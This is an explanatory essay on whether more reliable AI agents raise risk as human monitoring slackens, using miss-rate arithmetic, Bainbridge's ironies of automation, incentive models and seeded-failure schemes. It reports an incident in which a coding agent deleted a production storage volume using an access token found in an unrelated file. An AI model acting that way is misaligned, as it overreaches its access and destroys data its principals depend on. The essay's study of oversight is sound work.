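# Whether more reliable AI agents raise the risk from rare failures as people monitor them less

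## What is the claim that more reliable agents could be more dangerous?

Several researchers and at least one AI developer have argued, for reasons that only partly overlap, that an AI agent can become more reliable and more dangerous at the same time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or running code. People usually check some of an agent's work, and how closely they check depends in part on how often they have seen it go wrong. If a coding agent breaks something about once a week, its users soon learn to read every change line by line before they accept it. A later version might break something only about once a year. After months without a fault, many users will accept changes at a glance, and nobody will be looking for the yearly fault when it happens.

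The failure rate, p, is the share of an agent's actions that go wrong, and reliability is 1 minus p. If the coding agent makes 5,200 changes a year, or a hundred a week, one fault a week is a failure rate of 1% and one fault a year is a failure rate of about 0.02%. Monitoring means any human checking of an automated system, whether by approving an action beforehand, watching it happen or reviewing it afterwards. Writers on AI often call this human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what a system does. The miss rate, m, is the share of failures that the human monitor does not catch in time. A failure counts as caught only if the monitor responds early enough and well enough to prevent the damage, so an operator who spots a fault but fumbles the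 correction has missed it. The number of uncaught failures is the number of actions multiplied by the failure rate and the miss rate.

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, and missing failures as a result. Definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, finds broad agreement on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. An agent that seldom fails may need less checking, so someone who checks a more reliable agent less is complacent only if they check it less than its remaining failures warrant.

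There is some evidence that people behave like the users in the example. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI and found that repeated success made them see less value in further checking. One participant described examining the system's work until satisfied with it, then handing the job over without much thought. Another had gone back to verifying things after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a plausible defect that passed the automated checks, and sometimes introduced a defect that failed them. Participants readily identified the defects that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, and were often highly confident when they did. The interviews are few and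 rely on people's memory of their own lapses. The experiment varied the kind of defect, not how often the agent failed, so it shows that people miss convincing faults but not that they miss a larger share of them as an agent improves.

### Bainbridge and the operator who is left to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. She started with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him from the system. The designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator also has to check that the automatic system is working properly and, if it isn't,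 call someone more experienced or take over himself.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely abnormalities and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. She came closest to the modern claim when she added that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plant managers traditionally tried to solve this by making operators keep a written log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

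Operators also have difficulty checking a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. A computer may weigh more factors than the operator can, and do so faster, so the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault, because the controller compensates for a drifting variable until the drift is too large to correct, and the operator sees nothing unusual until then. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which fits what Dissanayake and colleagues later observed with coding agents.

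Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be good at controlling the plant by hand. An operator who has to act at once also has no time to get a feel for what the plant is doing, which operators of manually controlled plants did by coming into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator is needed, so the situation calls for unusual actions, and Bainbridge argued that these require more skill and a lighter workload than average. Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

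*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts the point about skill into an equation. In its model, people gain skill when they work through cases in which the AI fails, and lose skill on the cases they leave to the machine. To keep skill from declining, a person must stay actively engaged in at least a share h of the cases, where

h = γ / (φp + γ).

Here p is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, the required share is 50% when the AI fails 10% of the time and about 91% when it fails 1% of the time. According to the paper, a radiology department that wants to preserve its radiologists' unaided skill must have them read more than 90% of cases without decisive help from the AI.

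How much the required share rises as the AI improves depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper shows that the share still rises if checking a correct output also teaches something, unless correct outputs teach exactly as much as failures do. But the rise can be slight. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as working through a failure, the required share goes only from about 15% to about 17% with the same values of φ and γ. The important unknown is therefore how much people learn from checking correct outputs, which can't be derived from the algebra.

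Bainbridge gives reasons to expect that operators of a smoothly running plant will notice a smaller share of its faults and handle them less well. She reports no experiment of her own and no accident counts from before and after automation, and she does not argue that reliable plants have more accidents than unreliable ones. Some of her reasoning carries over to AI agents better than the rest. The half-hour limit is for someone watching a display, whereas a programmer reviewing a finished change can choose when to look and take as long as necessary. Her remark about equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time applies to the programmer with little adjustment.

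### Who makes the claim about AI

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley turned Bainbridge's observations into a general rule, the "automation conundrum". As *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports it, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. The rule combines the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, with reliability. These can vary separately, since an agent can take on more of a job without doing any of it more reliably. Mitchell and colleagues, who apply Bainbridge directly to AI agents, focus mostly on the degree of automation. In their reading, the more the system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness decay. Evidence that people lose skill when they delegate whole tasks supports this view,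 but it does not by itself show what happens when an agent does the same task more reliably.

Management researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon raise a similar worry based on incentives, arguing that stronger AI can make it harder to motivate people to stay vigilant. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews their work alongside related models. It also cites a result by Guan and colleagues that the machine with the highest accuracy on its own may not give the best performance once people work with it. The AI developer Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was the best aligned it had released, which roughly means the most disposed to act as its makers intend, and that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

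Different writers make different versions of this claim. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects that when a more reliable model does go wrong, it will probably have had more responsibility, more important tasks and less active supervision. Less supervision makes a failure harder to catch, while more important tasks make it more harmful whether or not anyone is supervising. Much of the writing on this subject does not distinguish these two effects.

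### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statements above contain three claims:

- People catch a smaller share of the failures that occur. In the terms defined earlier, the miss rate rises as the failure rate falls.
- More failures go uncaught in total, for the same amount of work.
- Expected harm rises, because people use more reliable agents more and give them weightier work. Expected harm is the number of uncaught failures multiplied by the average damage each one does.

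The coding agent from the opening example shows how much these can differ. The figures below are invented. In them, users who read changes line by line miss one fault in ten, and users who approve changes without checking them miss every fault.

| Agent and how people use it | Failures a year | Miss rate | Uncaught failures a year | Damage from each | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
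| Errs weekly, users read every line | 52 | 10% | 5.2 | $1,000 | $5,200 |
| Errs yearly, users wave changes through | 1 | 100% | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Errs yearly, users wave changes through and give it access to live customer data | 1 | 100% | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Between the first row and the second, the miss rate rises tenfold. Users now miss every failure, which fits Bainbridge's description of the inattentive operator. Yet uncaught failures fall from about five a year to one, and expected harm falls with them. The users lose part of the benefit, since failures become 52 times rarer and uncaught failures only about five times rarer, but they are still better off than before. They also save the hours they used to spend reading code.

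The total can also rise. If the line-by-line readers had missed only one fault in a hundred, about half a failure a year would have got past them, and switching to the better agent would have roughly doubled that number. The same improvement in the agent, with the same sharp drop in checking, can therefore make things better or worse depending on how good the checking was before.

In the third row, the number of uncaught failures stays at one and the harm rises a hundredfold, only because of what the agent can now access. Expected harm can rise even without complacency. If the users went back to reading every line and missed only one fault in ten, it would be $10,000 a year, still nearly twice as much as with the agent that erred every week. Using the agent for more work has a similar effect, since a lower failure rate across many more actions can produce as many failures as before.

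An accident at PocketOS, a car rental platform, illustrates how much the damage from an agent's failure depends on its access. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article published by IBM, reports that in April a coding agent doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing, ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It then deleted a storage volume, using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The company lost its production database and the backups, and thirty hours later its founder was still working to restore service. IBM ran the article under the line that agents fail harder the better they get. One accident cannot support that trend, because it doesn't show how often agents of this quality fail or what weaker agents would have done with the same token.

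The three claims need different measurements. An experiment can test whether the miss rate rises by varying how often a machine fails and counting the faults people overlook. Testing whether more failures get through also requires the failure rate on comparable work before and after the improvement. Testing the claim about harm requires all of this, plus how much people use the agents, what the agents are allowed to access and how much harm each failure does. Evidence from laboratory experiments, aviation, supervised driving and AI agents at work has to be judged against all three claims. A finding that people overlook more of a reliable machine's faults does not settle the other two claims.

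## When would fewer failures leave more of them uncaught?

After an agent improves, more of its failures go uncaught only if people's checking gets worse by a larger factor than the agent's failure rate falls. Uncaught failures per action, u, are the failure rate multiplied by the miss rate:

u = p × m

If p halves and m doubles, u stays the same. The equation follows from the definitions of the two rates and needs no assumption about how people or agents behave.

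The product appears in work on quite different systems. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) applies it to test cars with a human supervisor. The total failure rate includes the rate at which the car's automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) applies it to paid workers who check an AI's output. The AI errs with probability p, the worker corrects an error with probability q, and the final output is wrong with probability p(1 − q). The condition and limit below come from simple arithmetic on this product, not from either paper.

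### The condition

Suppose an improvement lowers the failure rate from p₀ to p₁ and the miss rate goes from m₀ to m₁ as people relax. Uncaught failures per action rise if p₁m₁ is greater than p₀m₀, which is the same as

m₁ / m₀ > p₀ / p₁.

An agent that fails half as often leaves more failures uncaught only if the miss rate more than doubles. If it fails a tenth as often, the miss rate has to rise more than tenfold.

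For small improvements the condition can be put as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Treating the miss rate as a function of the failure rate, m(p), and differentiating the product gives

du/dp = m + p × dm/dp = m(1 + ε), where ε = (p/m) × dm/dp.

The elasticity ε is negative if people miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. If ε is between −1 and 0, making the agent more reliable still reduces uncaught failures, but by a smaller proportion than the failure rate p falls. Uncaught failures rise as p falls only if ε is below −1. Evidence that people grow complacent about reliable machines shows at most that ε is negative.

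The miss rate can also rise without anyone becoming less attentive. Suppose an agent fails 100 times in 10,000 actions, and 90 of those failures are obvious and 10 are subtle. Its reviewers catch all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. If the developers then eliminate the obvious failures, the miss rate jumps from 10% to 100%, but ten failures still get through. This is the borderline case, in which the miss rate rises by the same factor that the failure rate falls. It is plausible for coding agents, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed defects that passed the automated checks. The number of uncaught failures rises only if reviewers start to miss failures they would previously have caught, or if the new agent produces convincing failures that the old one didn't.

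### The limit

The share of failures people miss, m, cannot exceed 1, so u never exceeds p. Once the failure rate drops below p₀ × m₀, fewer failures get through than at the start even if nobody is watching. Uncaught failures can increase only while p is between p₀ × m₀ and p₀. They can increase by at most a factor of 1/m₀, which would happen if people stopped checking altogether after a negligible improvement in reliability.

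The following invented figures show a total that rises and then falls. They are per 10,000 actions.

| Failure rate | Failures | Miss rate | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 100% | 0 | 5 |

From the first row to the second, the failure rate halves but the miss rate rises sixfold, so the number of uncaught failures triples. In the third row nobody is watching, but the agent fails so rarely that only five failures go uncaught. The threshold p₀ × m₀ in this example is 1 in 1,000. An agent that fails less often than that leaves fewer failures uncaught than the original, even if nobody supervises it. If it fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 times, whether it does depends on what share of failures people still catch.

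Uncaught failures can rise most in organisations that monitor well. If reviewers already miss half of all failures, less monitoring can at most double the number that go uncaught, and an agent that fails less than half as often is certain to reduce it. If reviewers miss only 1%, uncaught failures can rise up to a hundredfold, and the failure rate must fall by more than a factor of 100 to guarantee a reduction. A large rise is therefore most plausible where careful human checking has compensated for a mediocre agent.

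The condition can hold even for someone who knows exactly how good the AI is. In the formal model of *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, a worker with limited hours spends a fixed time t₀ setting up each project and then chooses a time t for reviewing the AI's output. A longer review catches more failures but leaves less time for other projects. The worker misses a share e⁻ᵗ of the AI's failures, and the best review time satisfies

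t + t₀ + 1 = eᵗ / p.

The paper does not report the share of projects that still fail after review, but rearranging its equation gives that share as p × m = 1/(t + t₀ + 1). A better AI leads the worker to review for less time, so the share grows until the worker stops reviewing. For example, setting up a project might take as long as a review that would catch about 63% of failures (t₀ = 1). If the AI always fails, 32% of projects are still wrong after review. If it fails 70% of the time, 38% are. At a failure rate of 50%, the worker stops reviewing and half the projects are wrong. Below that rate, the share equals the AI's failure rate, so it returns to 32% only when the AI fails 32% of the time.

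The worker in this model is better off throughout, because less reviewing means more projects and more successes in total. But when a project fails, the worker loses only the reward it would have earned. A worker who had to pay for the damage from a deleted database would presumably review for longer. The model shows that an elasticity below −1 is possible under reasonable-looking assumptions, but experiments are needed to find out whether people's miss rates really rise that steeply.

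### More use and higher stakes

The limit applies to uncaught failures per action. Expected harm also depends on the number of actions, N, and the average damage from each uncaught failure, D:

expected harm = N × p × m × D.

If people use the improved agent for ten times as much work, the third row of the table becomes 100,000 actions with 50 uncaught failures, five times as many as at the start. If each failure also does ten times as much damage, expected harm is fifty times what it was at the start. If use grows by a factor n and damage per failure by a factor d, expected harm is certain to be lower only once the failure rate falls below p₀ × m₀ / (n × d). In the example, this threshold is 1 in 10,000 with ten times the use, and 1 in 100,000 if each failure is also ten times as harmful. If use and damage per failure keep growing, no fixed failure rate is low enough to guarantee an improvement.

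How much the growth in use matters depends on what would have happened without it. If the extra 90,000 actions replace work in which people made more errors, total failures fall even though the agent's own failures rise. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers the objection that weak oversight is acceptable if AI errs less than humans do. It replies that where errors can be severe or irreversible, the absolute number of serious failures is what matters, and this number grows if volume rises faster than the error rate falls. For instance, three times as many submissions with half the error rate contain 1.5 times as many errors. This argument is strongest for submissions that nobody would have made without AI. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Applications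 that would not otherwise have been made add to the examiners' work without replacing anyone else's errors.

Growth in use can raise the miss rate too. Naito starts from the premise that review is substantive only if reviewers have enough time to review every item properly. If examiners have time to check 1,000 applications properly and 2,000 arrive, they must either skip half or check each one less thoroughly. He cites research on patent examiners who were given less time per application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Their problem was a shortage of time rather than complacency, so sharper attention would not have solved it. If the workload grows at a compound rate, hiring only delays the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling review capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Naito describes the capacity constraint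 as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so these figures illustrate the model and do not predict when a real office will be overwhelmed.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) includes damage per failure in its formula for expected loss, which multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that it leads to harm and by the severity of the harm. The paper's elasticity measures how expected loss responds when an organisation automates more. The model assumes that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation, and that the chance of harm from a failure depends only on that level. It can therefore show the effect of giving a system more authority, but not the effect of people becoming less vigilant because the system has become more reliable.

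Their main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 deployed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before its staff stopped the system, or nearly $10 million a minute. A fault that staff find after ten minutes and one they find after 45 may both count as missed, because the damage has begun, but the second costs far more. Inattention can therefore raise D as well as m. Srivastava and Sah estimate that a five-minute emergency stop and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, but this depends on their assumption that only 15% of failures would then have led to harm. They also infer from this one loss that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing, which a single accident cannot establish.

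### Failures that happen together

Many copies of one model may share a weakness and fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies are at work and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. On average, one copy fails per day, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more copies fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If a shared weakness makes them all fail together, all 1,000 fail on about one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days.

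If damage is proportional to the number of failures, expected harm is also the same. It is higher when failures make each other worse. For example, a hospital might be able to work around one faulty system but not all of them at once. When failures are shared, the people monitoring may see a perfect record for years and then face a thousand failures in a day, with only enough staff to handle one. But a thousand simultaneous failures are hard to overlook, and whoever recognises the cause may be able to switch off every copy.

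Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put the effect into a formula. They separate each AI trader's actions into a part that pushes the market price towards an asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs of traders, the variance of the average remainder across N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

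Adding traders shrinks the first term, because their individual quirks cancel out, but leaves the second unchanged, because it does not depend on N.

They then gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher general capability scores were more strongly correlated, while coming from the same provider made no statistically significant difference. A firm that buys models from several companies may therefore get less protection than it expects. Averaging over any number of models would still leave a variance of 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. These 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them. A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Ross and colleagues point out that better reasoning may also reduce σ², and that the second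 term grows only if the correlation rises by more than σ² falls.

In their simulated market, adding AI traders brought prices closer to the true value as long as the traders had sound information. The researchers then gave every trader commentary that unanimously claimed the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. One of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% with neutral commentary. Because the researchers caused the shared error themselves, the experiment shows how much damage a common mistake can do in such a market, but not how often real agents make one.

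An older literature on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, reaches mixed conclusions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each member alone, and even without an unexpected shock. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) suggests that where joint failure would be catastrophic, training models on separate portions of the data may be better than making one model as accurate as possible. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, do not think an analogy with crops is enough to show that monoculture is bad, and they doubt that it makes systemic exclusion more likely, as when every employer rejects the same applicant. Their doubts concern decisions about people in areas such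 as hiring and lending, so they apply only partly to agents that delete files or place trades.

Error detection can also drop suddenly when an automated checker breaks down after human reviewers have lost skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much to spend on keeping the reviewers in practice. A better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is running, so the organisation spends less on it. The managers in the model are not complacent, because they foresee the loss of skill and accept it. In the paper's numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the weakest detects 86.8%. When the checker first breaks down, these rates fall to 21.5% and 75.0%. If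 these rates stayed fixed, the organisation with the best checker would still miss fewer errors overall unless the checkers were down more than about 19% of the time. The threshold is higher if reviewers regain their skill during a breakdown, as they do in the model. However, most of the errors that get through may do so within a short period.

### What an observer would have to measure

To tell whether uncaught failures have become more common, an observer needs the failure rate and the miss rate from before and after the improvement. The later miss rate is unnecessary if the new failure rate is below p₀ × m₀, the earlier rate of uncaught failures. To estimate expected harm, the observer also needs the number of actions and the average damage from uncaught failures. The average for all failures could mislead, since reviewers may catch the minor ones and miss the serious ones. Judging the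 risk of a disastrous day also requires knowing how often failures coincide.

Ordinary records are a poor guide to how many failures go uncaught, because they include only the failures someone noticed. Naito points out that institutions likewise respond only to the errors they detect. In the table above, caught failures fall from 90 to 20 to none, so a manager who counted them would see steady progress while uncaught failures tripled. The same count can also occur with very different numbers of uncaught failures. Twenty caught failures in 10,000 actions could mean 50 failures with 60% missed, which leaves 30 uncaught, or about 22 failures with 10% missed, which leaves about two.

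Seeding failures, or inserting them on purpose, is one way to measure the share that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 40% of the seeded failures and 20 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones. The estimate depends on how closely the seeded failures resemble real ones, and Yin and colleagues caution that it takes care to make deliberate errors look like an AI's natural mistakes. The method also fails when reviewers catch nothing, because there could be any number of real failures. In that case, someone has to re-examine a sample of the accepted actions more carefully than the usual reviewers did.

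The miss rate also depends on when the reviewers are tested. In Gan and Gan's illustration, they miss 0.7% of errors while the best checker is running and 78.5% just after it breaks down. It depends too on how many false alarms the organisation tolerates. If reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 21.5%, even though they are no more skilled. A comparison between an old agent and a new one therefore has to hold the false-alarm rate constant, or at least report it.

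## Would a sensible supervisor check less as an agent improves?

A sensible supervisor would check less as an agent improves, and would stop altogether once a check cost more than it saved. Suppose that checking an action costs c, that a check catches a failure with probability d, and that each failure caught saves a loss of L. If the agent fails with probability p, a check saves p × d × L on average, so it is worth making only while

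p > c / (dL).

For example, a check might take $1 of a reviewer's time and catch 90% of failures, each of which would otherwise cost $10,000. The threshold is then a failure rate of 1 in 9,000. The table gives average costs per action above and below that rate.

| Failure rate | What the supervisor does | Cost of checking | Loss from failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,000 | Checks | $1.00 | $0.125 | $1.125 |
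| 1 in 10,000 | Keeps checking | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Stops checking | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

When the failure rate falls from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 10,000, the supervisor stops checking, and the loss from failures rises eightfold, from $0.125 to $1.00 per action. This happens because the share of failures that go uncaught rises tenfold while the failure rate falls by only a fifth. The loss does not return to $0.125 until the agent fails only once in 80,000 actions. The total cost per action still falls, from $1.125 to $1.00, because the supervisor no longer spends a dollar checking each one.

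A supervisor who pays for both the checks and the failures is right to stop checking when the agent fails once in 10,000 actions. Continuing to check would reduce losses from failures but cost ten cents more per action overall. An improvement in the agent can never raise the total cost for a supervisor who follows this rule, because checking every action gets cheaper overall as failures become rarer, and the supervisor stops only if stopping is cheaper still.

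The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a failure costs $1 million instead of $10,000, checking pays until the agent fails less than once in 900,000 actions. Suppose the agent improves from 1 failure in 8,000 actions to 1 in 80,000, and its users respond by giving it work in which a failure costs $1 million. A check now saves $11.25 on average, ten times as much as it did with the worse agent, so they have more reason to check. The rule applies to each action separately, so a supervisor may sensibly approve a spelling correction without checking it and still examine every command that deletes data. Because the rule compares averages, it suits losses that the supervisor can absorb. If a single failure could bankrupt a firm, the firm should keep checking at lower failure rates than the rule suggests.

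### Checking less is not always complacency

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticised their field's use of the word "complacency" on similar grounds, arguing in 2000 that infrequent monitoring is complacency only if it falls below the optimum. An operator with several instruments to watch has to neglect each of them some of the time, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that rarely fails. That operator will occasionally miss a failure, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki also object, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

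Applying their test requires knowing the optimal amount of checking, which differs between models. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while they do other things. This optimal frequency is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it worse by the model's measure. Under the threshold rule, however, the right amount of checking depends on the failure rate, so the same operator could be complacent by one standard and sensible by the other.

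### When other people bear the loss

The supervisor's choice becomes a problem for society if other people bear part of the cost of failures. Suppose each failure still costs $10,000, but the supervisor bears only $1,000 of it. The supervisor now stops checking when the failure rate falls to 1 in 900, even though checking is worthwhile for society as a whole until the rate falls to 1 in 9,000.

If the agent improves from 1 failure in 800 actions to 1 in 1,000, the supervisor stops checking, and the supervisor's own average cost per action falls from $1.125 to $1.00. But the average total cost to everyone rises from $2.25 to $10 per action. That total would have fallen to $2 if the supervisor had kept checking. In this case, a better agent leaves people worse off overall, even though the supervisor knows the exact failure rate and responds to it sensibly.

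Economists have found a similar gap between private and social interests in how people prepare for unlikely events. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2012) models people who can process only limited information and have to choose which situations to think through in advance. They end up unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the right response is unrelated to what they normally do, and if each person has more reason to act a certain way when others do too. An AI agent's rare failure is likely to meet at least the first two conditions. The paper also identifies when society would be better off if people thought harder about unlikely situations than they choose to.

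Employees who review an agent's work usually bear only a small part of the loss from a failure. Their employer can try to use pay to give them a stronger reason to check, but this becomes more expensive as the agent improves.

### What it costs to pay for attention

Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer can often see only whether the final result is right, not how carefully someone reviewed the AI's output. When the AI is nearly always right, so is the result, even if the reviewer made no effort.

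A simple case used by Yin and colleagues shows how fast the cost grows. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, corrects a share e of the AI's errors, and bears a cost of e²/2 for the trouble. The employer pays a reward R for each correct result. A result is correct if the AI got it right or the reviewer fixed it, which has probability 1 − p + pe, so the reviewer chooses e to maximise

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

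A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and raises the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer therefore increases effort until the two are equal, at e = Rp. To obtain a given effort, the employer has to offer

R = e / p.

If the employer wants the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the reward must be 5 when the AI fails 10% of the time, 50 when it fails 1% and 500 when it fails 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 in every case. At a failure rate of 1%, a reviewer who does nothing collects 49.5 on average and one who catches half the errors collects 49.75, so almost all of the money goes on results that would have been right anyway.

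If the employer leaves the reward at 50, the reviewer's effort falls as the AI improves. At a failure rate of 2%, the reviewer catches every error. At 1%, the reviewer catches half, so one result in 200 is still wrong after review. At 0.5%, the reviewer catches a quarter, and about one result in 270 is wrong. The first improvement therefore leads to errors getting past the reviewer when none did before, and later improvements reduce the number that do.

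Yin and colleagues prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. If pay is linear in the number of correct results and the reviewer cares only about average pay, the employer must spend at least C/p per task on average, where C is a constant that depends on the effort required. Another theorem covers any rule that bases pay only on accuracy, including bonuses for high scores and random spot checks. For such a reviewer, the minimum is then C × log(1/p), which also grows without limit as p falls, but much more slowly. When the failure rate p falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p grows a hundredfold and log(1/p) only doubles.

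The proof of this second theorem requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible failure rate. An employer who knows the current failure rate and can adjust the rule to it can get the same effort for less pay. In the simple case with a failure rate of 1%, the employer could judge tasks in batches of 100 and pay a bonus of about 82 only if the whole batch is right. The reviewer would again choose to catch half the errors, and the average pay would be about 0.5 per task instead of nearly 50. With a failure rate of 0.1% and batches of 1,000, it would still be about 0.5. However, the employer has to find out whether every result in the batch is right, which may cost more than the review did, and a reviewer who works exactly as agreed gets nothing for about four batches in ten.

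Both theorems also assume that pay cannot be negative. If an employer could fine the reviewer 50 for each missed error, the incentive would be the same as with a reward of 50 for each correct result, and the fines would average only 0.25 per task. But the fine must also grow in proportion to 1/p, so for rare failures it soon exceeds what an employee could pay.

Knowledge at Wharton, in a partly AI-generated summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three possible responses for a rational firm: limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because people stay more engaged with it. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. The threshold rule shows why this would help. In the opening example, a $1 check saves only $0.90 on average if the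 agent fails once in 10,000 actions and nobody can tell where. If all the failures fall within a recognisable 1% of actions, the failure rate there is 1 in 100 and a check saves $90.

Colliard and Zhao (2025) reach a related conclusion about finance workers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*. In their model, better AI makes an investment project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to prevent shirking. These results come from models, but there is some experimental evidence that people do cut their effort. In an online fact-checking task in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, participants tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. The models predict this, although it could also be what a sensible person would do when a confident prediction is more likely to be right.

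### Paying reviewers to catch seeded failures

Yin and colleagues propose that employers pay reviewers a bonus for correcting seeded failures. Each task has a probability ρ of containing one, and the employer already knows the right answer to it. In the simple case, a bonus of b gives the reviewer an expected gain of ρbe from effort e, at a cost of e²/2. The reviewer chooses

e = ρb,

which does not depend on the AI's failure rate. If one task in 20 contains a seeded failure, a bonus of 10 is enough to make the reviewer catch half of all errors, real and seeded. The average bonus is 0.25 per task, whether the AI fails 1% of the time or 0.001% of the time. The employer also has to pay for preparing the seeded failures and removing any that the reviewer misses.

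The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to recognise a seeded failure without checking the output. Employers can create seeded failures by altering correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors that look unnatural. They can also reuse real mistakes that the AI made and someone later corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited and shrinks as the AI improves. They also include only the kinds of mistake that somebody noticed, so a reviewer who trains on them may get no better at spotting kinds that everyone has missed so far.

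Reviewers who can partly tell seeded tasks from ordinary ones still make some effort on the ordinary ones. Their effort depends on the probability they assign to a task being seeded. If clues in an ordinary task lower that probability from 5% to 4%, the reviewer's effort in the simple case falls by a fifth. Only reviewers who can always identify ordinary tasks in advance have no reason to check them.

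The employer also needs to know roughly how reviewers respond to money. Yin and colleagues tested a case in which reviewers responded only 25–75% as strongly as the employer expected, and the scheme still gave more precise statistical estimates for the same budget than methods that ignored incentives. But all of these tests used simulated reviewers whose behaviour followed the equations. The tests cannot show whether real people would stay attentive for a bonus on one task in 20, or learn to spot the seeded failures.

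Seeding can make people check, but it does not make the checks worth their cost. In the opening example, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the supervisor bearing the whole loss, each extra check would cost $1 and save $0.90 on average. Seeding makes most sense where failures are common enough for checking to be worthwhile for society as a whole, but reviewers have too little at stake to check properly.

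### Sudden changes in how people work

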